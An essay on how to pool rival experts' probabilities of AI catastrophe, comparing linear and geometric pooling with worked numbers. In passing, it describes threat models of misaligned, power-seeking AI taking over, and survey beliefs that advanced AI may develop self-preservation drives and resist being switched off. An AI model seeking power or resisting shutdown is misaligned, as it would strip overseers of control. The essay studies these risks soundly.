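# Pooling rival AI threat models into one probability of catastrophe

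## Rival threat models and what their probabilities refer to

Researchers disagree widely about the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts it at 10% and another at 0.1%, and a government office wants a single figure to plan with. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called opinion pooling, and statisticians and philosophers have long studied it. These two experts differ because they accept different threat models, meaning different accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including the causes, steps and necessary conditions, rather than because one is more optimistic about a shared account. So before pooling their numbers, it helps to ask what each one is a probability of.

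The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study from April and May 2023 that brought together eleven specialists who worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

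### Three routes to catastrophe, and a view that doubts them all

Much of the existing research concerns power-seeking AI systems that are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into steps: some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity is permanently disempowered. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns probabilities to a similar chain of premises and arrives at roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

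Humans could gradually lose influence without any machine trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this dependence ends once machines outcompete people in almost every role. One pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts with capable AI, which leads to its widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to live.

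Deliberate misuse can happen even if the AI works as intended. For example, someone could use an obedient system to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

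The view that AI is a normal technology conflicts with all three threat models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated it in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effects on society, that harm arises when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it, and that institutions have many chances to intervene along the way. They also argue that keeping AI under control is not especially hard and doesn't require solving alignment first. If they are right, none of the three catastrophes is likely. They still expect AI to have profound effects, comparing it to electricity, and want societies to meet potentially catastrophic risks by building resilience.

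### Probabilities, odds and weights

In this debate, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10% is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to count a frequency. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the uncertainty is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, so probability is not always the best tool for it. Experts still give probabilities, and those are the estimates available to pool.

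If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 (0.111) | −2.20 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 (0.001) | −6.91 |

The two experts' probabilities both look small and differ by 9.9 percentage points. Their log-odds differ by 4.71, as much as those of 50% and 99.1%. Much of the dispute over pooling is about which scale better captures how much the experts disagree.

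A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" form a partition. So do "extinction", "survival in permanent disempowerment" and "neither", which divide the same future more finely. A pooling rule combines several people's probabilities over a partition into a single set. Most rules also need weights, which are non-negative numbers that add up to one and determine how much each person counts. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, geometric pooling averages the log-odds, and in supra-Bayesian pooling a decision-maker updates on the experts' probabilities as evidence. With equal weights on 10% and 0.1%, linear pooling gives about 5% and geometric pooling about 1%.

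### Assumptions that exclude each other

Two threat models can be "incompatible" in several senses, which require different calculations. In the strict sense, their assumptions cannot all be true.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion largely by assumptions of this sort. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligent AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else, which presupposes that the builders can control the system. Under the extinction doctrine, the technology advances as fast and reaches as far, but its builders cannot control it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but never becomes transformative enough to cause either dominance or extinction. Any two of these doctrines contradict each other on at least one proposition.

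Narayanan and Kapoor see the same kind of conflict between their own position and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superintelligence is close. They argue that both are coherent worldviews with different accounts of how technology affects society, and that anyone who mixes parts of the two risks contradiction. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

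An intermediate probability can still be sensible for someone who does not know which worldview is right. Someone who has to bet on a coin, and knows only that it has either two heads or two tails, should put heads at 50%, although neither kind of coin has that chance of landing heads. In the same way, 5% can be a sensible degree of belief even if no adherent of either worldview would accept it as a description of the world.

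Establishing that two models exclude each other takes some care. Gradual disempowerment and normal technology are rivals, yet both allow for slow change without sudden jumps in capability. They disagree about whether people will remain necessary to the institutions that serve them. Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic case (adoption is slow) from their safety case (control is feasible), and they regard it as coherent to accept one and reject the other. A threat model may therefore contradict only one of the two cases. Even models that exclude each other do not necessarily cover every possibility, since both may be wrong and some of the probability belongs to accounts that nobody has yet written down.

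### Routes that could both be real

The threat models are often compatible. In the same century, a misaligned system might seize power and a terrorist group might release a virus that an AI helped to design. Amadori and colleagues place sudden takeover and the gradual ceding of control under a single doctrine. An expert's probability may therefore be small because it covers only one route to catastrophe. For example, the 5% in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* excludes catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people and those in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power.

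With several routes open, a planner wants the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe, and averaging cannot supply it. Take a forecaster who gives 5% to power-seeking, 4% to gradual disempowerment and 2% to misuse. The chance of at least one cannot be below 5%, because catastrophe through power-seeking is already enough. It cannot be above 11%, the sum, which it reaches only if no two of the catastrophes can occur together. In general:

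max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If the three routes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.894, which leaves a 10.6% chance of catastrophe. The mean of the three numbers is 3.7%, lower than the forecaster's figure for power-seeking alone. Other kinds of average don't help, since no average can exceed the largest of the three numbers, and the total chance of catastrophe is at least that large.

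For small probabilities like these, the combined probability is just under their sum if the routes are independent. The dependence between routes matters much more when the probabilities are larger. With 40%, 30% and 20%, the combined probability can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and it is 66.4% if the routes are independent.

Independence is probably a poor assumption for AI, and it can make the total too high or too low. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they presuppose uninterrupted progress in AI, and the power-seeking account needs very capable systems too. If progress stalls, both become less likely, and this shared dependence lowers the forecaster's total from 10.6% towards 5%. But one route can also pre-empt another, since a successful takeover would leave no human institutions to decline gradually, and that raises the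 total towards 11%. If each number is the chance that its route happens first, the events are mutually exclusive and the total is the sum of their probabilities.

All of this applies to one person's probabilities. Adding a biosecurity specialist's 2% for misuse to an alignment researcher's 5% for power-seeking makes sense only if each is willing to defer to the other outside their own subject. But the biosecurity specialist may well think the power-seeking argument is nonsense, in which case the sum hides their disagreement about that route.

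### Different events under one name

The experts may also mean different things by "catastrophe". The same person can give 0.1% to extinction and 10% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity, because the second event includes the first. If the two experts at the start were estimating the probabilities of these two different events, they might agree about everything, and the pooled figure would not be the probability of either event.

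Definitions of existential catastrophe differ enough that the same outcome can count under one and not under another. In its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous through the capital they own or through public transfers, while AI systems come to make nearly all economic decisions and direct nearly all resources to ends of no use to humans. They consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if living standards hold up. Under the Institute's definition, this outcome would not be an existential catastrophe, because output is enormous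 and billions of people are alive.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists as a separate premise the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Separating it seems right to me, because the premise is partly a value judgement, and two people can disagree about it while forecasting the same future.

 

The Institute's results suggest that the wording matters a lot. It also asked both groups for the probability that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or bring average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, a ratio of 1.3, compared with more than 160 on the earlier question. The new question changed both the outcome and the time span, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed, but timing must account for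 a good deal of the difference. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say what comes after the world they describe, so a low probability on their view covers a limited period. The choice of outcome matters too. One reader who commented on the study, and otherwise sided with the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

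This kind of confusion is easy to fix by asking everyone the same question, with a fixed partition and a fixed date, but that does not make the experts agree. The participants in the 2023 study all answered the same question about 2100, and their answers were 20% and 0.12%.

### What an expert's number takes for granted

Even when the event is the same, a number may or may not include the expert's doubts about the threat model behind it. A model-conditional report takes the model for granted. It is the probability of catastrophe C if the model M is right, P(C | M). An all-things-considered report allows for the model being wrong:

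P(C) = P(M) × P(C | M) + P(not M) × P(C | not M)

Suppose an expert thinks the power-seeking account has a one-in-three chance of being right, and that catastrophe is 30% likely if it is right and 0.1% likely if it is wrong. The expert's model-conditional probability of catastrophe is 30%, and the all-things-considered probability is about 10%. In an interview, the expert could report either one as "my probability".

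The difference is proportionally largest for very low probabilities. If an expert's own model implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but the expert sees a 10% chance that a rival model implying 20% is right, the expert's all-things-considered probability is 2.1%, about twenty times higher. Conversely, if the median sceptic's 0.12% in the 2023 study was an all-things-considered probability, the sceptic gave at most a 0.6% chance to any model that implies the worried group's 20%. A sceptic may be that sure, but this is a much stronger claim than "my model gives a very low number", and the figure alone does not show which the sceptic meant.

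Jaime Sevilla, who has written at length on combining forecasts, suggests choosing the pooling rule according to this distinction. He would average the probabilities for model-conditional reports from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and average the log-odds for all-things-considered reports. If exactly one of several models is right, the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the model-conditional chances, each weighted by the probability that its model is the right one. Experts who give all-things-considered reports have already allowed for the chance that their model is wrong. Sevilla thinks their remaining disagreement is more likely to come from different information, and there he prefers averaging the log-odds, though he offers this as a best guess and with less confidence. For reports of 10% and 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives a result almost five times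 as high as averaging the log-odds, so the pooled estimate can depend heavily on which kind of probability the experts had in mind.

Amadori and colleagues observe that many experts hedge across the doctrines, and few say by how much. Someone who reports 10% may already have given substantial weight to the sceptics' model. In that case, averaging the 10% with a sceptic's 0.1% counts that model twice. The only reliable way to avoid this is to ask experts separately for the probability of catastrophe under each model and the probability that each model is right.

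### Evidence that experts differ over models

The evidence so far that experts hold different threat models comes from what a few writers say about themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for such differences in a larger group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short text. Field drew the statements from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to help extract the main objections to AI safety.

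The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People with the first view expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives", and tended to think that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People with the second view tended to think that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be mere tools, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that self-preservation drives will emerge. Safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for academics.

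These are beliefs about mechanisms, and they correspond closely to steps in the power-seeking argument. A person who thinks that AI systems will have no goals, and that an off switch will always work, has rejected the threat model rather than merely giving it a modest probability. Bengio and colleagues similarly trace disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

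The survey supports this only in part. Field inferred the clusters from pairwise correlations, most of them modest. The camps also overlap, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks overstated. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The analysis relates beliefs to one another and not to stated probabilities of catastrophe, so it cannot show how much the two views explain a gap such as 10% versus 0.1%. The nine statements also focus on autonomous AI. Other threat models appear only in the free-text answers, where one respondent complained that people attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI and overlook slow structural harms, and another feared unethical corporations more than evil machines.

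Field thinks unfamiliarity better explains some of the scepticism. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to trust the off switch (a correlation of −0.30). If unfamiliarity is the cause, some low estimates come from people who have never considered the threat model, so those estimates are weak evidence against it.

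Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain the scepticism in the 2023 study. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study, compared with 31 for the worried group, and that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments as a guide to the future. The worried participants started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic's estimate had changed by 0.02 percentage points.

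## Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If n experts put the probability of catastrophe at p₁, …, pₙ and have weights w₁, …, wₙ, the pooled probability is

P(C) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) traces weighted averaging to Stone in 1961, and perhaps to Laplace. If one report is 10% and a sceptic's is 0.1%, equal weights give 5.05%, and raising the sceptic's weight to nine tenths lowers the result to 1.09%. The arithmetic doesn't settle what a weight means. Rival threat models offer one case in which a weight has an exact meaning.

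### When exactly one model is right

Suppose that exactly one of the threat models M₁, …, Mₙ is right, and that each expert gives a model-conditional report. The law of total probability applies to any set of mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility. To find the probability of an event, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the event in that case, and add up the results. Here the cases are the models:

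P(C) = P(M₁) × P(C | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(C | Mₙ)

This is linear pooling, with each model weighted by the probability that it is right. The experts supply the conditional probabilities and the planner supplies the weights. A planner who accepts the set-up and the inputs can't coherently report any probability other than the weighted average.

The known models seldom cover every possibility. Suppose a planner gives 30% to a model that implies a 20% risk, 60% to the view of AI as normal technology, which implies a 0.1% risk, and the last 10% to accounts that nobody has written down. The two known models contribute 6.06%. The unknown accounts could add anything from nothing to 10%, so the total lies between about 6% and 16%. If the planner instead rescales the two known weights to add up to one, the result is 6.7%, but the planner is then assuming that the unknown accounts are, on average, as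 dangerous as the known ones.

Weights can also have a looser meaning. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, suggest that a weight represents how well the planner believes one expert's probabilities represent appropriate beliefs, compared with the other experts'. Dietrich and List suggest that weights could reflect competence. These readings suit experts who share a model and differ in judgement, but a threat model can be wrong, so its weight is the probability that it is right.

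Linear pooling requires each expert's weight to be the same for every event, so a planner cannot give a biosecurity specialist more weight on misuse and an alignment researcher more weight on takeover. As Dietrich and List point out, weights that vary from event to event can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose the specialist gives 2% to catastrophe through misuse, 1% to takeover and 97% to neither, while the researcher gives 10%, 20% and 70%. If each gets nine tenths of the weight on their own subject, and they share the weight equally on "neither", the pooled figures are 2.8%, 18.1% and 83.5%, a total of 104.4%. In the derivation from total probability, each weight is the probability that a model is right, which does not depend on which of its predictions a planner asks about.

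### A floor under the pooled risk

No term in the sum can be negative, so the pooled risk is at least as large as any single term:

P(C) ≥ wᵢpᵢ

A planner who gives a 10% chance to a model that implies a 20% risk must therefore put the risk at 2% or more, however low the risk is under the other models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the other group. If a planner treats each median as the risk given that group's model, the worried group's model must get a weight below 4.4% for the pooled risk to be below 1%, and below 0.4% for it to be below 0.2%. The same reasoning sets a minimum for the chance of escaping catastrophe, so even a small weight on an optimistic model rules out near-certainty of doom.

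Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to a single expert. Suppose a report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is model-conditional, meaning that it assumes the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, so an all-things-considered probability has to add the probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, this adds one in a million. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

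Their main example comes from particle physics. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The two researchers' corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

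Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for extra uncertainty tends to raise an estimate that is already close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. It tends to lower an estimate close to 100%. They also accept that no argument can rule out its own failure, but further independent arguments help because all of them would have to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic and safety cases might work like this for AI. Suppose that either case, if correct, would make catastrophe very unlikely, that each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that their flaws are independent. The chance that both are wrong is then 1%. If the risk would be 20% in that event, this possibility adds 0.2 percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe, compared with 2 points if there were only one case.

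Ord and colleagues say the hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. They think we have very little idea what that probability is for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Geneva. In the AI debate, we can at least take candidate figures from the rival threat models. But a flaw in the sceptics' argument would not show that the worried group is right, because catastrophe might be unlikely for some other reason. The correction also applies only to estimates that assume the forecaster's model is right. If 0.12% is an all-things-considered estimate, it already allows for error.

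### Updating before or after averaging

Averaging probabilities before new evidence arrives can give a different result from averaging them afterward. Suppose one expert puts catastrophe at 50% and another at 10%, with equal weights, and both accept that a new finding is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by four. The first expert's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and the second's rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 30.8%. The average of their new probabilities is 55.4%. Averaging before the finding arrives gives 30%, or odds of 3:7, and multiplying those odds by four gives 12:7, or 63.2%.

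*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) sets out a theorem about this mismatch that Madansky proved in 1964. With two experts and fixed weights, the two routes agree only if one expert has all the weight, if the experts assign the event the same probability given the evidence, or if they thought the evidence equally probable beforehand. The requirement that the routes always agree is called external Bayesianity, and linear pooling with fixed weights fails it. Dietrich and List warn that when a rule fails this requirement, people can manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose evidence. In the example, an official who wanted a reassuring figure could get 55% rather than 63% by releasing the finding before the experts reported.

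The remedy is to let the weights change. Suppose the finding has an 80% chance of turning up if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Before it arrived, the 50% expert should have given it a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. For the 10% expert the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The planner multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the evidence, and then rescales:

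new wᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(E) / (w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E))

| | 50% expert | 10% expert | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence, equal weights | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| After the evidence, equal weights | 80% | 30.8% | 55.4% |
| New weights | 0.66 | 0.34 | |
| After the evidence, new weights | 80% | 30.8% | 63.2% |

The two routes now agree, a result Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Raiffa (1968). They illustrate it with two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought a horse called Sugar had very likely won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that she won, it seems natural to trust Daniel more about today's race, since his record is now better. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that failing external Bayesianity may not be a serious fault in linear pooling.

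Evans and Guo reach the same formula by treating the choice of which expert to rely on as another unknown and applying Bayes' rule to it. If each expert stands for a threat model, the new weight is the probability that the model is right given the evidence. Keeping the weights fixed would then be a mistake, because the evidence would update the probability of catastrophe but not the probabilities of the models. Dietrich and List consider linear pooling defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the evidence. Their judgement is convincing for fixed weights, but much less so when the weights are probabilities of models and change with the evidence.

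Reweighting is difficult in practice because the planner needs to know how probable each expert considered the evidence before it arrived, and hindsight can distort answers given afterwards. The weights also don't change if the experts expected the evidence equally, however much it matters to each of them, and this may be the usual situation with AI. The participants in the 2023 study looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The calculation measures changes in the participants' own estimates, not a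 planner's weights, but it suggests that evidence from the next few years will only weakly distinguish between the two views.

### Mennen's case for the average

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen defends linear pooling. The essay opens with a person who would bet on an event at odds implying a probability of 1%, and against it at odds implying 10%, but would take neither side in between. Mennen suggests that such gaps arise partly because another person's willingness to bet is evidence that they know something. The two limits then mark how far the first person's probability might have to move if they learned what the other knows. A coherent present probability is the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If 1% and 10% are equally likely, that average is 5.5%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%.

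Mennen next argues that pooled probabilities have to add up to one. In the example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third, the only answer that adds up to one and treats the experts alike and the events alike. Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. One reader replied that the results could be rescaled to add up to one, as geometric pooling does when it is applied to all the events together. Mennen objected that the probability of A would then rise from 32.5% to 33.3% just because someone had also asked about B and C.

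The essay also applies the mixture argument to experts. The average is the right probability if one expert has well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others have nothing to add, and their answers give no clue as to which expert is the good one. Mennen accepts that other situations call for other methods. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, a planner who combines the evidence should arrive at 10%, which is below both reports. Mennen recommends the average as a rough default for people who don't know how the experts' evidence is related.

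### Very low estimates barely register

The main objection to averaging is that it nearly ignores how low a low estimate is. If one expert says 10% and the other says 1 in 1,000, the average is 5.05%. If the second expert says 1 in 10,000 instead, the average is 5.005%. Averaging the log-odds would lower the result from 1.04% to 0.33%. An expert who can justify 1 in 10,000 presumably knows something that an expert at 1 in 1,000 does not, and it seems wasteful to discard that knowledge.

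Mennen gives three replies. First, an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims remarkable knowledge, even though the first expert's number is far more extreme. Second, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a single unreliable source can move their average by any amount, whereas it can move the average of many probabilities only slightly. Third, Mennen argues that decisions depend on probabilities rather than log-odds, so the possibility that the higher estimate is right deserves more attention than the exact size of the lower one.

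The coin example shows that a more extreme probability can come from someone who doesn't know more, but it doesn't show that this is usual. A reader of the essay built a simulation in which well-calibrated experts look at the same process at different times, and nobody knows who looked last. Experts who look later know more, and their probabilities tend to be further from 50%. Averaging the log-odds did better across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that the reasons were compelling.

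The reply about unreliable sources holds for absolute changes in probability, but not for relative ones. In another reader's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth, who doesn't understand lotteries, puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, a million times what nearly everyone believes. The floor that protects a planner from overconfident sceptics also keeps the tenth person's mistake in the result. But the outlier may be right, as in an example from someone else in the discussion, where ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10.

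The numbers are the same in both stories, so a formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result for both. The weights have to reflect the difference. If exactly one model is right and the model implying 10% has half the weight, the average is about 5% whether the other implies 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because the risk is negligible either way if that model is right. If a sceptic has strong evidence, the sceptic's model should get more weight. This is a good answer to the objection, provided that the planner has some basis for setting the weights.

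### Where the weights could come from

Equal weights avoid having to judge the experts or their models, but the result depends on how they are counted. If each expert gets equal weight, a model's weight is the share of experts who hold it. In the 2023 study, the worried group's share was one half because the organisers had recruited eleven people for each side. If each model gets equal weight instead, the result depends on how the models are divided. A model that implies 20% and one that implies 0.1% average to 10.05%. If someone splits the first into a fast and a slow version, each still implying 20%, the average rises to 13.4% without any new evidence.

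Weights can also depend on how well experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements, works this way. As *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes, experts usually give a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for each quantity, and the product of two scores determines their weights in a linear pool. One score measures calibration, or how well the stated ranges match the true answers, and the other rewards informative answers. Critics object that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. Calibration tests also need a lot of data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and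 that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

AI catastrophe has no past cases to supply seed questions, so the questions have to concern nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well, but treats extending this to long-range questions as an open problem. The first results are discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

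Across all the tournament's questions, the superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, but individual questions can strongly favor one group. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Starting from equal weights, the reweighting formula would give the domain experts 79% of the weight based on that result alone. But their forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon capture were further off than the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result is also weak evidence about the threat models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles to catastrophe come after AI gains a capability and before that capability affects society, so someone who shares their view could also have expected the medal.

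The same tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, as a proxy for accuracy on questions that can't be scored for decades. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst 20%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Weighting forecasts by this skill would therefore favour low estimates. The skill may well reflect an understanding of other people's arguments, but people with typical views can also do well by assuming that others agree with them, and holding a typical view is not evidence that it is correct.

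If every model were wrong, even plentiful evidence would not solve the problem of how to weight them. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that weights updated by Bayes' rule then tend to concentrate on the model whose predictions come closest to the truth. A planner could end up almost certain of a false threat model because its rivals were worse. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises this problem for statistical models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect the true one to be among the candidates. A list of threat models drawn up by people has the same weakness. Both papers favour stacking, which chooses the weights that would have best predicted data held back from the models. Stacking works when there are many outcomes to predict, but a catastrophe would happen at most once.

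Until the models have been tested, the weights mostly reflect the planner's own judgement of the arguments. When one model implies a 20% risk and the other 0.12%, the pooled risk is roughly a fifth of the weight given to the first. If the planner can't decide whether that weight should be 10% or 50%, the pooled risk could be about 2% or about 10%.

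## Averaging the log-odds

Geometric pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities together, where linear pooling adds them up. The planner first chooses a partition. For each outcome S in it, the planner raises every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

P(S) = c × P₁(S)^w₁ × P₂(S)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(S)^wₙ

With equal weights, the product is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Whenever the experts disagree, these means add up to less than one over the whole partition, so the constant c scales them all up by the same factor to make the total one.

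Take reports of 10% and 0.1% with equal weights. The geometric mean is √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.0100 for catastrophe and √(0.9 × 0.999) = 0.9482 for no catastrophe. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9582, gives 1.04% and 98.96%. For a yes/no question there is a shorter way to the same answer. The constant cancels in the ratio of the two outcomes, and taking logarithms leaves a weighted average:

log-odds of C = w₁ × (expert 1's log-odds) + … + wₙ × (expert n's log-odds)

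The two experts' log-odds are −2.20 and −6.91. Their average is −4.55, which is again a probability of 1.04%.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) mentions one interpretation of the rule, which is that it averages the experts' evidence. Suppose both experts started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The first needed evidence that multiplied the odds by 11 to reach 10%, while the second needed evidence that divided them by about 10 to reach 0.1%. These two shifts almost cancel on the log scale, so the pooled probability is close to the original 1%.

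### Why the order of updating doesn't matter

The main theoretical argument for geometric pooling is that it satisfies external Bayesianity, which linear pooling with fixed weights does not. Madansky proposed this requirement in 1964. The idea, as described in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, is that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

The proof takes a few lines. Let L(S) be the probability of the evidence if outcome S is the true one, and suppose that all the experts agree on L. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies P(S) by L(S) for every outcome and then rescales. Pooling the updated probabilities gives, apart from rescaling,

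[P₁(S)L(S)]^w₁ × … × [Pₙ(S)L(S)]^wₙ = P₁(S)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(S)^wₙ × L(S)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights add up to one, so the last factor is L(S). The right-hand side is therefore the original pool multiplied by L(S), which is what a planner gets by pooling first and updating afterwards. Two sets of probabilities that are proportional and both add up to one must be identical.

In the earlier example, the experts start at 50% and 10%, and the finding multiplies each one's odds by four. Pooling first gives odds of √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, which the finding raises to 4/3. If the experts update first, their odds become 4 and 4/9, and the geometric mean is again 4/3. The pooled probability is 57.1% either way, whereas averaging the probabilities gave two different answers.

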